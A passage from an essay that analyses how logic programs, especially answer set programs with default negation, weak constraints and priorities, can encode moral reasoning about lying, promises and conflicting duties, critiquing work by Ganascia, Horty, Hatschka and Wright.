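The first version can go badly wrong when the program has to act on its verdict. Suppose a company's chatbot answers questions truthfully unless the answer would help someone dangerous:

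```
tell(X) :- asks(X), not dangerous(X).
```

A violent man asks a program for his former wife's new address, and the program gives it to him because nobody has recorded that he is violent. In the usual story about the murderer at the door, you already know that he is a murderer, although a real murderer would rarely tell you this.

One can also write a rule for the case in which nobody knows:

```
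ask_someone(X) :- asks(X), not dangerous(X), not -dangerous(X).
```

Together, the two conditions mean that we can derive neither that X is dangerous nor that X isn't. Gupta and colleagues class this as "unknown", the middle of five grades that the two negations can express: true, possibly true, unknown, possibly false and false. The rule for `tell` must also change to require `-dangerous(X)`. Otherwise the program will refer the question to someone and still give out the address.

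No program above contains p, H or h. Whoever typed `not` or `-` has already compared the harms, or should have.

### Rebutting and undercutting

A fact can defeat a rule by supporting the opposite conclusion (rebutting) or by stopping a consideration from counting (undercutting), and programmers write the two differently. Here is a rule about promises:

```
ought(A) :- promised(A), not ab(d_promise(A)), not -ought(A).
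```

It means that you ought to do what you promised, unless the rule doesn't apply or something else establishes that it is not the case that you ought to. For the friend you were going to meet when you came across an accident, we add a rule with the opposite conclusion:

```
-ought(meet_friend) :- accident.
```

For the promise to the swindler, we add a rule that disables the first one:

```
ab(d_promise(A)) :- fraud(A).
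```

After the accident, the answer set contains `-ought(meet_friend)`. After the fraud, it contains neither `ought(pay)` nor `-ought(pay)`. Kahl calls exceptions like the accident strong and exceptions like the fraud weak.

The difference appears when there is another reason for the same act. If a court orders you to pay the swindler and the program has a default rule about court orders, it will derive `ought(pay)`, because the fraud disabled only the rule about promises. In the accident case, `-ought(meet_friend)` also blocks any other default rule for meeting your friend that contains the same condition, `not -ought(A)`. This is a crude version of what Ross had in mind, since the accident defeats every such rule however important the meeting was.

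Without the condition `not -ought(A)`, the program would derive both that you ought to meet your friend and that you don't have to. This contradiction would leave it with no answer sets, so you couldn't use it to draw useful conclusions about your other promises either.

### Adding an exception

To allow for surprise parties, we add one line to the version of the rule against lying that uses `ab`:

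```
ab(d_lie(X)) :- surprise_party(X).
```

As with the abnormality predicate in first-order logic, we don't have to change anything else. (This line only stops the program from condemning the lie. If we also want it to conclude that the lie was all right, we need a second line with `-wrong(X)` as its head.)

The new line treats a party as absent unless someone mentions one. Kahl recommends this short form when we have complete information about the exception, and the cancellation axiom when we don't:

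```
ab(d_lie(X)) :- lie(X), not -surprise_party(X).
```

This is also one line, but it is much more demanding because the program can no longer conclude that a lie is wrong until someone has established that it didn't involve a surprise party. Ten exceptions written this way would require ten negative facts about every lie, which is the requirement that made the first-order rule so hard to use. A sensible programmer would probably use the cancellation axiom for exceptions that involve a death and the short form for surprise parties.

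The program can derive some negative facts, so nobody has to enter them all. In one of Kahl's examples, parents normally care about their children, but people born in a certain mythical country don't. Kathy was born in Moldova, and the program has a rule that nobody is born in two countries. It therefore derives that she wasn't born in the mythical country and concludes that she cares about her child Jim. It reaches no conclusion about whether Jim's father, Pit, cares about him, because Pit's birthplace is unknown. Without the cancellation axiom, it would conclude that Pit cares too.

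One could write similar rules about lies, such as a rule that a lie on an official form saves nobody's life. That rule would have been terrible in occupied France, where such lies saved lives.

### When nobody has looked

A program without the fact `train` is the same whether someone checked the track and found no train or nobody checked. This is a serious objection to using `not` carelessly, but missing information is sometimes evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example based on work by the computer scientist Robert Moore. If you don't know of a sister, you can infer that you don't have one, because you would certainly know if you did.

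So a programmer can write down when silence is informative:

```
-train :- looked, not noticed_train.
cross :- -train.
```

Default negation now applies only after someone has looked for the missing information. The bus drivers' instructions have this structure and also specify what counts as looking.

A search for a life that a lie might save is harder to define. The person who lied has an obvious incentive to say that a life was at stake, and the person who heard the lie is, in the original case, the murderer. The objection does not apply to default negation when someone would have recorded the fact if it were true, but many of the facts that excuse a lie could be true without anyone recording them.

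### Open texture

The programs so far use words such as "dangerous" and "fraud" as if it were already settled when they apply. Many moral words have what philosophers call open texture, meaning that their ordinary use settles some cases but not others. Hart's legal example was a rule against vehicles in a park, which clearly covers cars but may or may not cover roller skates.

*Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) gives an example from customer service. An advertisement that appeals to emotions can be a good way to reach customers or a way to manipulate them. The program described in the paper learns rules from judged cases, but a person or another program must first decide whether the answer in each case "exploits emotions" and include that among the facts it receives.

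Strong negation doesn't remove the difficulty. If you know everything about an advertisement, including what it made people feel and what they bought, and still can't say whether it was manipulative, you have no good reason to include either `manipulative(ad)` or `-manipulative(ad)` in the program. The case is unknown, and examining the advertisement further won't settle it. A rule that draws no conclusion here at least doesn't imply that the question has an answer. A rule with `not manipulative(X)` clears the advertisement, and its output doesn't show that someone was unable to decide.

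This objection doesn't affect the reasoning from facts to verdicts. If fraud disables a promise and this was fraud, the promise gives you no duty, however hard it was to decide that it was fraud. But in many moral disputes, most of the difficulty is in deciding whether a word like "fraud" applies.

### Exceptions that nobody listed

All three ways of writing an exception protect only against missing facts about exceptions on the list. Suppose the list contains only saving a life, and a nurse tells a woman with dementia that her dead husband will be home soon. We know this lie saves nobody, so we add `-saves(X)`. All three versions, even the most cautious, then derive that the lie was wrong, because the program has no atom for the consideration that matters.

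A particularist will say that no list would have been long enough. Valaris extends this worry to reasoning of every kind. For example, Jacinta hears the doorbell and infers that Amit is home. She surely doesn't follow the rule "whenever the doorbell rings, believe that Amit is home". She knows that Amit went out without his keys to take the children to tennis practice, and that he is likely to come straight back. A default rule could represent her inference, but she might be the only person who ever uses it, and only once. The rule would also just record what she had already worked out, that Amit is a more likely explanation of the doorbell than someone collecting for charity.

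The line about surprise parties likewise records somebody's judgment that it is all right to lie about them. The program only applies that judgment, and a person would have to make the next one, about the woman with dementia.

In partial defense of default rules, Horty and the philosopher Mark Schroeder have argued that a system of rules can accommodate Dancy's examples, in which a consideration stops counting or starts to count the other way. Valaris grants this if "rules" is understood broadly enough, but he thinks the rules that accommodate these examples only describe how someone works out what the evidence supports. That may be a good objection to a theory of how people reason, but it is weaker against a program. Jacinta's rule is useless after tonight, but people commit fraud every day, so a rule that records one good judgment about fraud can be used many times.

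It also matters which rules a particularist rejects. In *Particularism About Arguments*, Alhambra (2024) distinguishes rules about what counts as a reason from rules about how to weigh reasons, and divides each kind into absolute and defeasible rules. The rule about promises above is a defeasible rule about what counts as a reason, so a particularist who rejects only absolute rules can accept it.

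If anything can be a reason in a suitable context, then the color of your shoelaces seems to have the same standing as pain. This is a problem for particularists who also reject defeasible rules. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge pressed this objection, and according to Hicks (2014), Dancy, Lance and Little tried to preserve a difference between the two, while Alan Thomas accepted that "the normative landscape is flat". One way to preserve the difference is to call pain a default reason, which counts unless something stops it. *Turning on Default Reasons* argues that nearly every way of distinguishing default reasons from other reasons is either implausible or too weak to help the particularist.

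If the landscape were flat, a programmer would have no grounds for including `saves` and leaving out shoelaces. But people routinely judge lies without checking anyone's shoelaces, and they don't seem to make mistakes because of it. This suggests that a fairly short list covers most of the cases a program will have to handle. It doesn't help with the nurse's case, though, which isn't unusual.

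## Conflicting duties: priorities, weights and dilemmas

Suppose you promised your sister that you would go to her play and promised a colleague that you would work his shift, and both turn out to be on Saturday night. Nobody tricked you into either promise, and neither is an exception to the other. You just can't keep both. Here is the case as a program:

```
promised(play).
promised(shift).
clash(play, shift).
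clash(shift, play).
blocked(A) :- clash(A, B), ought(B).
ought(A) :- promised(A), not blocked(A).
```

The last two lines mean that a duty blocks anything that clashes with it, and that you ought to keep every promise that isn't blocked. Like the program with the choice between lying and telling the truth, this one has two answer sets. One contains `ought(play)` and `blocked(shift)`, and the other contains `ought(shift)` and `blocked(play)`.

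If your sister's play matters more, we can add that as a fact and change the rule about blocking:

```
stronger(play, shift).
blocked(A) :- clash(A, B), ought(B), not stronger(A, B).
```

The duty to the shift can no longer block the duty to the play, so the only answer set contains `ought(play)`. Without the fact that states which duty is stronger, the program still has two answer sets, and someone has to decide what the two sets imply about your duties.

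### What holds in some answer set and what holds in all

One option is to accept a duty if it appears in at least one answer set. You then ought to go to the play and ought to work the shift. This is a real moral dilemma, because whatever you do, you will fail to do something you ought to have done. The other option is to accept only what holds in every answer set. You then have a duty to go to the play or work the shift, but no duty to do either one in particular.

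In articles from 1994 and 2003, the philosopher John Horty used default logic to study such conflicts, following a suggestion by Bas van Fraassen, who had criticized standard deontic logic for assuming that moral dilemmas are impossible. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Horty's 2012 book, *Reasons as Defaults*, contrasts an "ought" that needs support from at least one extension (default logic's equivalent of an answer set) with one that needs support from all of them. Only the second version is free of moral conflicts.

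The usual argument against real dilemmas goes like this:

1. You ought to go to the play.
2. You ought to work the shift.
3. So you ought to do both.
4. If you ought to do something, you can do it.
5. So you can do both, which is false.

If we accept every conclusion that appears in at least one answer set, the argument fails at line 3, because no answer set contains both duties. It therefore doesn't follow that you ought to do both. When two duties are compatible, one answer set can contain them both, and the inference works.

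In *Moral conflict and its structure*, Brink (1994) thinks that the principles behind this argument, and some more secure ones, give us reason to doubt that there are dilemmas. He accepts that some conflicts have no solution, but thinks that your only all-things-considered duty in such a conflict is to satisfy one or the other of the prima facie duties. We get the same result by requiring that a duty hold in every answer set.

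This seems right about Saturday night. It is harder to accept when a parent can save only one of two drowning children. If she saves her son, Brink's view implies that she did everything she ought to have done, though many people would expect her to feel otherwise. Her grief doesn't show that he is wrong, because even an outweighed duty can leave a reason for regret, as when you miss a meeting to help accident victims, and Brink agrees that she had a prima facie duty to save her daughter.

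Under either reading, a machine has to choose one answer set and act on it. The readings differ more in how the machine should describe its choice. It can report that it did its duty if only the conclusions shared by all answer sets count, but it has to report that it violated a duty if every answer set counts.

*Two approaches to the formalisation of defeasible deontic reasoning* (Prakken, 1996) compares Horty's special logic for duties with an alternative that adds ordinary principles about obligation to an existing default logic. The alternative keeps the principle that nobody ought both to do something and not to do it. A reviewer of the article finds this odd, since both methods are supposed to make sense of dilemmas. The program about Saturday night is odd in a similar way, because its blocking rule prevents any one answer set from containing both duties, so the dilemma appears only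 when we compare the answer sets.

### Horty's theory of reasons

Horty later developed default logic into a general theory of reasons. In this theory, a default X → Y links a consideration X to a conclusion Y that it supports. The arrow stands for a defeasible rule of inference, unlike the arrow of classical logic. Some defaults have priority over others, and d < e means that e is stronger than d. The order can be partial, so there may be two defaults that aren't equal in strength even though neither is stronger.

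As with answer sets, we guess and then check. The guess is a set of defaults to rely on, called a scenario. Relative to a scenario:

- A default is triggered if its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of the defaults in the scenario.
- It is conflicted if the negation of its conclusion follows from them.
- It is defeated if a stronger triggered default has a conclusion that conflicts with its own.
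- It is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding relative to it. Leaving aside some technical complications, each stable scenario gives one acceptable set of conclusions. A reason is the premise of a triggered default.

Take the promise to meet a friend and the accident you come across on the way:

d₁: promised → meet
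d₂: accident → help
d₁ < d₂

You promised to meet your friend, there has been an accident, and you can't both meet your friend and help the victims. These facts trigger both defaults in every scenario.

| Scenario | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither default | none | d₁ | d₂ | no |
| d₁ | d₂ | d₁ | none | no |
| d₂ | d₁ | d₁ | d₂ | yes |
| d₁ and d₂ | both | d₁ | none | no |

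You therefore ought to help. If we delete the priority, nothing defeats d₁. The scenario with only d₁ and the one with only d₂ are then both stable, so we again get two sets of conclusions.

The theory fits Ross well in one respect. Your promise still triggers d₁ in the stable scenario, so it is still a reason to meet your friend, which can explain why you should make it up to them. The promise to the swindler needs different treatment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Horty allows defaults about the strength of other defaults. The fraud triggers one of these, which lowers the strength of "promised → pay" below a threshold. A default below the threshold can't be triggered, so the promise is no reason to pay. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called considerations that exclude others in this way exclusionary reasons.

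Answer set programs can also reason about priorities, since `stronger` can be the head of a rule:

```
stronger(A, B) :- saves_life(A), promised(B), not saves_life(B).
```

This gives an act that saves a life priority over keeping a promise, unless keeping the promise would save a life too.

### Bonevac's criticism

Daniel Bonevac objects to Horty's treatment of defaults as rules for drawing conclusions, because such rules can't be conclusions themselves. Strictly speaking, then, one claim about what is a reason for what can never follow from another in Horty's theory. The same is true of answer set programs, where a solver derives atoms but never new rules. In *Defaulting on Reasons* (2018) and an article the following year, Bonevac worked on an alternative that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, combines a defeasible logic with separate operators for obligation and permission.

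He also raises a puzzle that goes back to the medieval logician Jean Buridan. Suppose you promise a neighbor a horse, and you own a black one and a brown one. You owe a horse, but there is no particular horse that you owe. We could write this as

promised → (give black or give brown)

But then your promise isn't a reason to give the black horse. That is strange, because if someone asked why you were leading the black horse to your neighbor's stable, you would mention the promise. So we might add a default for each horse:

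promised → give black
promised → give brown

You can give away both horses, so these defaults don't conflict. Both are binding, and you now ought to give your neighbor both.

A defender of Horty could add the premise that you will give at most one. This would produce two stable scenarios, and the only duty common to both would be to give a horse. But the premise might be false, since you are free to give more than one. Bonevac's own solution uses more than two truth values, and it adds to Horty's logic rather than showing that defaults are useless. The puzzle matters little for a conflict such as the accident, where each duty is to do one definite thing, but more for duties that leave people latitude, such as giving to charity.

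### Weak constraints

An ordinary constraint removes every answer set that breaks it. A weak constraint imposes a cost instead:

```
:~ lie. [2:1]
```

Any answer set that contains `lie` gets a penalty of 2 at level 1. The number before the colon is the weight and the number after it is the level. For each answer set M, a solver adds up the weights of the broken constraints at each level l to get a total, cₗ(M). M is better than another answer set N if cₗ(M) < cₗ(N) at the highest level where their totals differ. An answer set is optimal if no other answer set is better.

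Hatschka and colleagues use weak constraints to represent duties. One of their test cases is known as Plato's dilemma. You ought to meet a friend for dinner, but your child has an emergency and you ought to help. In slightly simplified notation, their program contains these lines:

```
emergency.
:~ emergency, -o(help). [1:3]
:~ -o(meet). [1:2]
:- do(meet), do(help).
```

Here `o(help)` means helping is obligatory, and `do(help)` means you help. The weak constraints penalize answer sets that leave out an obligation, and the last line means you can't do both. All of their programs also share some further rules. These let the solver guess what is obligatory, require you to do it, and impose a penalty of 1 at level 1 for each obligation so that the solver doesn't add unnecessary ones.

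No answer set can make both acts obligatory, because you would have to do both. The other possibilities have these minimum costs:

| Obligatory | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| help | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| meet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| neither | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Helping your child has the lowest penalty at level 3, so the solver doesn't need to compare the other columns. If we delete `emergency`, no option has a penalty at level 3, and meeting your friend is preferred because it has the lowest penalty at level 2.

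The winning answer set contains `-o(meet)`, which means that you have no duty to go to dinner after all. But it also pays 1 at level 2 for the dinner you missed. For the swindler, we would write

```
:~ -o(pay), not fraud. [1:2]
```

and keeping your money would cost nothing. The costs therefore preserve the difference between a duty that something outweighs and one that doesn't apply. A programmer who wanted a machine to apologize when appropriate could have it check which weak constraints it had broken.

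Weak constraints also avoid giving away the second horse:

```
:~ -o(give_black), -o(give_brown). [1:2]
```

This adds a penalty only if neither gift is obligatory. Every optimal answer set therefore contains an obligation to give one of the horses, and none contains both, since each extra obligation adds a penalty of 1 at level 1. Buridan might still object that each answer set contains an obligation to give a particular horse. You can see that you have a choice only by comparing the answer sets.

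### Two promises against one rescue

In Horty's basic theory, a stronger default defeats each weaker one separately. If the duty to help at an accident is stronger than the duty to keep a promise, it makes no difference whether you made one promise or ten. *The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty 2014) treats how reasons accrue, or add up, as a separate topic. In answer set programming, by contrast, weak constraints on the same level add up automatically.

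Suppose you can either stop and rescue someone, or drive on and keep promises to Ann and Ben. Give each promise a weight of 2 and the rescue a weight of 3:

```
rescue :- not drive_on.
drive_on :- not rescue.
keep(ann) :- drive_on.
keep(ben) :- drive_on.
:~ not keep(ann). [2:1]
:~ not keep(ben). [2:1]
:~ not rescue. [3:1]
```

If you rescue the person, you break both promises and incur a total penalty of 4. If you drive on, the penalty is 3. Driving on is therefore preferred, although the rescue would be preferred if it conflicted with only one of the promises.

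(These totals use the notation and counting of DLV, the solver that Hatschka and colleagues used. In clingo, one writes `[2@1]`, and the solver counts identical entries once. The programmer has to label them, as in `[2@1, ann]` and `[2@1, ben]`, or the two promises together will cost 2 and the rescue will win.)

That the promises win will seem wrong to most people if the rescue saves a life. We could raise its weight to 100, but then 51 promises would beat it, and 50 would tie. To make it win against any number of promises, we move it up a level:

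```
:~ not rescue. [3:2]
```

Driving on now carries a penalty of 3 at level 2, and the rescue carries none. The promises would matter only if the two options tied at level 2, so adding more promises would not change the result.

A higher level takes absolute priority even when little is at stake there. If the duty to prevent injuries is at level 2, preventing one scraped knee takes priority over keeping a million promises at level 1. So the programmer has to decide which duties can be traded off against one another. Hatschka and colleagues recommend a higher level when one duty is simply more important than another, and weights on a single level when several lesser duties might together match a greater one. For example, three duties of weight k balance one of weight 3k.

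### Ross and duties that nobody can rank

A fixed level for each type of duty is the kind of general rule that Ross thought nobody could give. If helping people always outranks keeping promises, you should stop for someone with a sprained wrist even if you promised to bring a friend insulin. With the opposite ranking, you should drive past the accident to keep a promise to meet for coffee.

One can avoid this by weighing individual promises instead of promises in general:

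```
:~ promised(A), not done(A), importance(A, W). [W:1]
```

W could be 500 for the insulin and 1 for the coffee. It can also include some extra weight for keeping a promise, as Ross's example of 1,000 against 1,001 units of good requires. But someone still has to choose W in each case, which Ross left to judgment.

Adding weights also assumes that each duty contributes the same amount whatever other considerations apply. If you promise Ann on Monday to come to dinner and repeat the promise on Tuesday, you probably haven't doubled the weight of your duty. Ross's comparison with judging a poem suggests he expected duties to combine in ways that addition doesn't capture.

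Some duties may also be impossible to compare. Suppose you can spend the evening with your dying father or with a friend who might otherwise harm herself, and you can't say that either duty matters more. If the two duties were exactly equal, any small extra consideration would settle the choice, such as being able to return a library book on the way to the hospital. Choosing on that basis would be absurd, so the duties don't seem to be equal either.

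Weights can't represent duties that are unranked relative to each other. If returning the book and going to your father each have a weight of 50, there are two optimal answer sets, which looks right. But if returning the book has a weight of 1 instead, the only optimal answer set is the one in which you go to your father. Horty's priority order does better here because it can leave the two duties unranked, even when the reason to return the book is weak.

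Hatschka and colleagues call it a "peculiar feature" of their method that weights and priorities make all obligations comparable. They say this caused no problems in their examples, but recognize that other systems of norms may need solutions that are not comparable. They suggest looking at solvers such as asprin, which choose more flexibly among answer sets.

The feature can cause trouble even when a programmer states only a few priorities. Their procedure for assigning levels puts the duties that aren't more important than any other at level 2. It then removes these duties, puts the least important of the rest at level 3, and so on. Suppose we say only that saving a life is more important than telling the truth or keeping a promise. Truth and promises go to level 2, and saving a life goes to level 3. Next we add a duty to be polite, and say that telling the truth is more important than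 politeness. Promises and politeness are now at level 2, truth is at level 3, and saving a life is at level 4. Telling the truth now beats keeping any number of promises, even though we never said which of the two was more important.

### Leaving the decision to an authority

The program could instead find the conflict and let someone else resolve it. Wright proposes this in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, which concerns legal duties and draws on Kant's philosophy of law. Kant wrote that a collision of duties is inconceivable. This seems false as a description of actual law, since one law might require drivers to stop at stop signs, another might forbid stopping in front of military bases, and a local agency might put a stop sign in front of a base. Wright therefore reads Kant's claim as a demand that the laws a state enforces be made consistent.

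Wright's main example is Alchourrón's case of the killer who is a minor. With `k` for "killer", `m` for "minor" and `p` for "ought to be punished", one might write each rule as an exception to the other:

```
k. m.
p :- k, not m.
-p :- m, not k.
```

The only answer set is {k, m}, because each fact switches off the other rule. The program reaches no verdict at all. Wright replaces this with rules that keep track of how the law has to change:

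```
k. m. a.
p :- k, not q1.
q1 :- a, not p.
-p :- m, not q2.
q2 :- a, not -p.
```

The atom `a` means that someone has acted, `q1` that the rule about killers needs a qualification, and `q2` that the rule about minors does. Besides the facts, the three answer sets contain {p, q2}, {-p, q1} and {q1, q2}. In the last, both rules are qualified and the court makes no ruling, so Wright adds a constraint that requires one. In the two answer sets that remain, the court either punishes the minor and qualifies the rule about minors, or doesn't punish her and qualifies the rule about killers.

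Wright rejects the policy of accepting only what holds in every answer set. That policy would establish that a minor has killed someone but leave open whether to punish her. On Kant's view, the state would then wrong someone whatever it did, because enforcement requires a definite ruling. But Wright doesn't want to treat the conflict as a permanent dilemma either. A legal authority has to choose one answer set and make the qualification explicit. In a second example, a shooting meets the definitions of both murder and self-defense. The program first returns two answer sets, one for each rule. Criminal law already allows killing in self-defense, so Wright adds that exception to the rule against murder, which leaves only the answer set that permits the shooting.

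This partly answers Alchourrón's worry that a defeasible logic lets judges hide their choices, because the solver lists the choices and the change to the law that each would require. The approach is less useful where there is no authority to decide. No court has jurisdiction over whether you go to your sister's play, and Kant's argument for deferring to public institutions was about disputes over rights. A machine may also have to act before anyone can rule, but it could use the same program to work out which cases to refer to a person when there is time.

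### Where the priorities come from

Some priorities follow from the rules themselves. A rule about penguins should override a rule about birds, because penguins are a kind of bird. Reiter's default logic doesn't build in this preference for the more specific rule, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that it can be added using Horty's priorities. The preference doesn't help with the accident, since accidents aren't a kind of promise. Legal systems have other conventions, such as preferring a constitution to a statute, with no obvious equivalent in ethics.

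For Plato's dilemma, Hatschka and colleagues rely on common sense to judge that the child's emergency overrides the dinner. That judgment is surely correct, but they used it to set the levels, so the program's answer just repeats it. The method is more useful when judgments about simple cases settle complicated ones that involve many duties.

How far they do so depends on the judgments. Suppose you think that one rescue of a certain kind outweighs one promise, but that two promises outweigh one rescue. If p is the weight of a promise and r the weight of a rescue, you have told the programmer that p < r < 2p. Now suppose three promises conflict with two rescues. If p = 2 and r = 3, they tie at 6. If p = 5 and r = 6, the promises win, 15 to 12. If p = 5 and r = 9, the rescues win, 18 to 15. All three pairs of weights fit your judgments, so the programmer would have to ask you about the new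 case.

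## Three theories of lying written as programs

In 2007, Ganascia wrote programs for Aristotle's, Kant's and Constant's views on lying, which are the founding example of answer set programming in ethics. All three programs model the murderer at the door, who questions a person called "I".

### Kant against Constant

Constant held that morality has many principles, some more general than others, and that we should apply whichever best fits the situation. He accepted a duty to tell the truth, but thought that "no one has a right to a truth that harms others". Kant replied that truthfulness in declarations is an unconditional command of reason. He also pointed out that a lie can go wrong. Suppose a murderer comes looking for your friend and you say he isn't at home, but he has slipped out without your knowledge. The murderer leaves, meets him in the street and kills him. Kant thought you would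 then share the blame, whereas you wouldn't if you had told the truth.

Most readers take Kant to mean that it is always unethical to lie, even to a murderer. In *Rightful Machines*, Wright (2018) argues that the essay is about a legal duty whose closest modern equivalent is the duty not to commit perjury. Kant thought courts and civil society depend on this duty, so that even a very good ethical reason can't create an exception to it. Lying under oath to save an innocent person is less obviously permissible than lying to a murderer at your own front door. Ganascia follows the usual reading, so if Wright is correct, the Kantian program tests a view that Kant didn't defend in that essay.

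### Aristotle and the least bad act

Without the parts that keep track of persons and goals, the main rules of the Aristotelian program are:

```
act(A) :- option(A), not unjust(A).
:- act(A), act(B), A != B.
just(A) :- worst(A,C), worst(B,D), worse(D,C), not unjust(A).
unjust(A) :- worst(A,C), worst(B,D), worse(C,D), not just(A).
```

The first line means you do whatever isn't unjust, and the second means you can't do two different things at once. In the other lines, `worst(A,C)` means C is the worst consequence of A. An act may count as just if another act's worst consequence is worse, and as unjust if another act's worst consequence is less bad. The `not` conditions prevent an act from being both. Another constraint requires "I" to give some answer.

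Every act counts as one of its own consequences. The worst consequence of lying is therefore the lie, and the worst consequence of telling the truth is the murder. The program also needs some values. Ganascia supposes that lying and murder are both bad, and writes this as:

```
worse(lie, X) :- not better(lie, X).
worse(murder, X) :- not better(murder, X).
better(X, X).
```

The first line makes lying worse than anything it isn't better than. The last line looks odd, but it is there to stop anything from being worse than itself. Since the program contains no other facts about what is better, lying is worse than murder and murder is also worse than lying. Either answer can then be just or unjust, which gives four combinations:

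| Telling the truth | Lying | Result |
|---|---|---|
| just | just | two acts at once, so no answer set |
| just | unjust | "I" tell the truth |
| unjust | just | "I" lie |
| unjust | unjust | no answer given, so no answer set |

Half of the answer sets therefore tell the truth and half lie. To exclude the truth, Ganascia adds a line that ranks a lie above a murder:

```
better(lie, murder).
```

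Nothing, including lying, is now worse than murder. Telling the truth can't be just, so the agent lies in every answer set. Ganascia admits that the theory doesn't justify this line, and uses the missing justification to introduce Kant, who wanted to derive right and wrong without ranking outcomes.

The even split looks like a moral dilemma, but it comes from the way the values are written. Someone who thinks lying and murder are both bad doesn't normally think that each is worse than the other. (Wright reports that in the journal version, a rule making lying worse than anything except murder leads every answer set to tell the truth. This is probably a slip, because that rule gives no reason to prefer murder to lying.)

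The attribution to Aristotle is also doubtful. As Wright objects, virtue ethics is mainly about the good judgment of a person of good character, and this program contains neither. Ganascia himself later presented a very similar program as a case of utilitarianism. That isn't quite right either, since a utilitarian would add up all the consequences of an act instead of looking only at the worst.

### Kant and the maxim open to everyone

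For Kant, Ganascia removes the ranking and the predicates for justice. An act now needs a maxim, which is the principle a person acts on, and "I" may adopt a maxim only if everyone could. A shortened version of the program, with one rule corrected, is:

```
person(i). person(peter). person(paul).
maxim(i, truth) | maxim(i, lie).
maxim(P, S) :- person(P), maxim(i, S).
untrust(P) :- maxim(P, lie).
trust(P) :- person(P), not untrust(P).
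ideal_world :- trust(P).
:- not ideal_world.
```

The second line lets "I" choose between two maxims, and the third gives everybody else the same one. The next two mean that you can't trust anyone whose maxim is to lie, but can trust everyone else. The last two require that at least one person can be trusted. If "I" adopt the maxim of lying, everyone else does too, so nobody can be trusted and the constraint removes that answer set. In the only remaining answer set, "I" tell the truth and the friend dies.

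The rule I corrected is the one defining the ideal world, which the conference paper prints as `ideal_world :- not trust(P)`.

 As printed, a world is ideal if there is somebody you can't trust. Universal honesty would then break the constraint and universal lying would satisfy it, so the program would recommend lying to the murderer. The text around the rule requires that one can trust at least one person, so the `not` is presumably a mistake, although the paper prints it twice. (The paper also uses the name `maxim_of_will` in the rule that extends the maxim to everyone, and `maxim_will` elsewhere. A solver would treat these as unrelated, so a lie by "I" would make nobody else a liar.)

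Wright quotes the Kantian rules from the journal version, *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming*. They define trust and its absence in the same way, but don't include an ideal world or a constraint that requires one. By themselves, they only label liars as untrustworthy, and the reader has to conclude that this is unacceptable. *Simulation des raisonnements éthiques par logiques non-monotones* (Larroque, 2014) restates the program with the rule `possible_society :- trust(P)`, which agrees with Ganascia's text.

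The journal version also extends the maxim to other people only if they don't already have a different one. Suppose Peter's maxim is to tell the truth. He keeps it whatever "I" do, so a constraint requiring one trustworthy person would allow "I" to lie. "I" would then be free riding on other people's honesty, which Kant's test is supposed to rule out.

Even the corrected program captures only part of universalization. It assigns the maxim to everyone but checks for only one consequence, the loss of all trust. Kant's example is a false promise to repay a loan. If everyone made such promises, lenders wouldn't believe them, and a false promise would no longer secure a loan. The program has no rule connecting a lie with what the liar hopes to gain. If someone adopts the maxim of stealing watches, the program produces a world of thieves and classifies it as ideal, because no rule connects theft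 with trust. Kim and colleagues proposed testing whether the thief's reasons would still apply if everyone acted on them, which excludes theft without a special rule.

### Constant and the undeserved truth

Ganascia had already sketched Constant's idea in *Toward Common Sense Ethic for Discreet Agents*, as a general rule to tell the truth and a more specific one about people who don't deserve it. In the 2007 program, the main rules come to this:

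```
principle(tell(H, truth)) :- hearer(H), not undeserving(H).
principle(tell(H, lie)) :- undeserving(H).
undeserving(H) :- worst(tell(H, truth), C), worse(C, tell(H, lie)).
```

The principle supports telling a hearer H the truth unless H doesn't deserve it, in which case it supports lying. H doesn't deserve the truth if the worst consequence of telling it is worse than a lie. The agent, "I", does what the principle supports.

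Every answer set lies to the murderer. Ganascia points out that this happens even though nobody has specified that lying is better than denouncing someone, which seems to give Constant's theory an advantage over Aristotle's. But the values still make murder worse than lying and lying worse than murder. The last rule uses only the first of these. One can see the effect by making it check both directions:

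```
undeserving(H) :- worst(tell(H, truth), C), worse(C, tell(H, lie)),
                  not worse(tell(H, lie), C).
```

The murderer now deserves the truth and is told it in every answer set. So the preference for lying over murder was built into the program by the choice of which comparison to make.

The rule also has little to do with what people deserve. Suppose an innocent neighbor asks where your friend is while the murderer listens at the window. The truth would still lead to a murder, so the program classifies the neighbor as undeserving. Lying may be right here, but not because of anything about the neighbor. The rule also compares the consequences of the truth with the lie itself, which leaves out what the lie might cause, so the program still selects the lie when both answers would get your friend killed.

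Wright also objects that Constant's principle might only release you from the duty to tell the truth. You would then be free to tell it anyway, a possibility that no answer set represents.

### The 2015 version

Ganascia (2015), in *Non-monotonic Resolution of Conflicts for Ethical Reasoning*, returned to the case with a more careful ranking. He begins with a John McCarthy story about a household robot, R781, whose designers have forbidden it to simulate love. When a mother neglects her baby, the robot must either let the baby starve or care for it in a way that breaks this rule. Ganascia's program resolves such conflicts, in which every option violates some norm, by choosing the act whose worst consequence is least bad.

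The new program treats murder and lying as equally bad. It has four answer sets because "I" and Paul face the same choice between lying and telling the truth, while Peter always tells the truth because his answer endangers nobody. "I" lie in two of the four. Adding `worse(murder, tell("I", lie))` removes the two answer sets in which "I" tell the truth. The new line doesn't mention Paul, so he still gives the friend away in one of the remaining answer sets.

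If we put this ranking into the 2007 program, the result for Constant changes. Murder is no longer worse than lying, so the murderer deserves the truth and gets it. Larroque repeats the claim that Constant's program needs no explicit preference between the two, but also requires "worse" to be transitive and allows nothing to be worse than itself. Lying and murder then can't each be worse than the other, since transitivity would make lying worse than itself. The program therefore produces the lie only if someone ranks murder as worse than lying.

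Ganascia also wrote a version for BDI agents, which are programs organized around beliefs, desires and intentions. It gives three results for three sets of values:

- If lying is worse than telling the truth, the agent tells the truth, even though someone dies.
- If we add that murder is worse than no murder, both answers are acceptable.
- If we replace this addition with the claim that murder is worse than lying, the agent lies.

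This is clearer than the 2007 program because it separates the belief that murder is bad from the belief that it is worse than a lie, and only the second decides the case.

### Two lies in a story by Sartre

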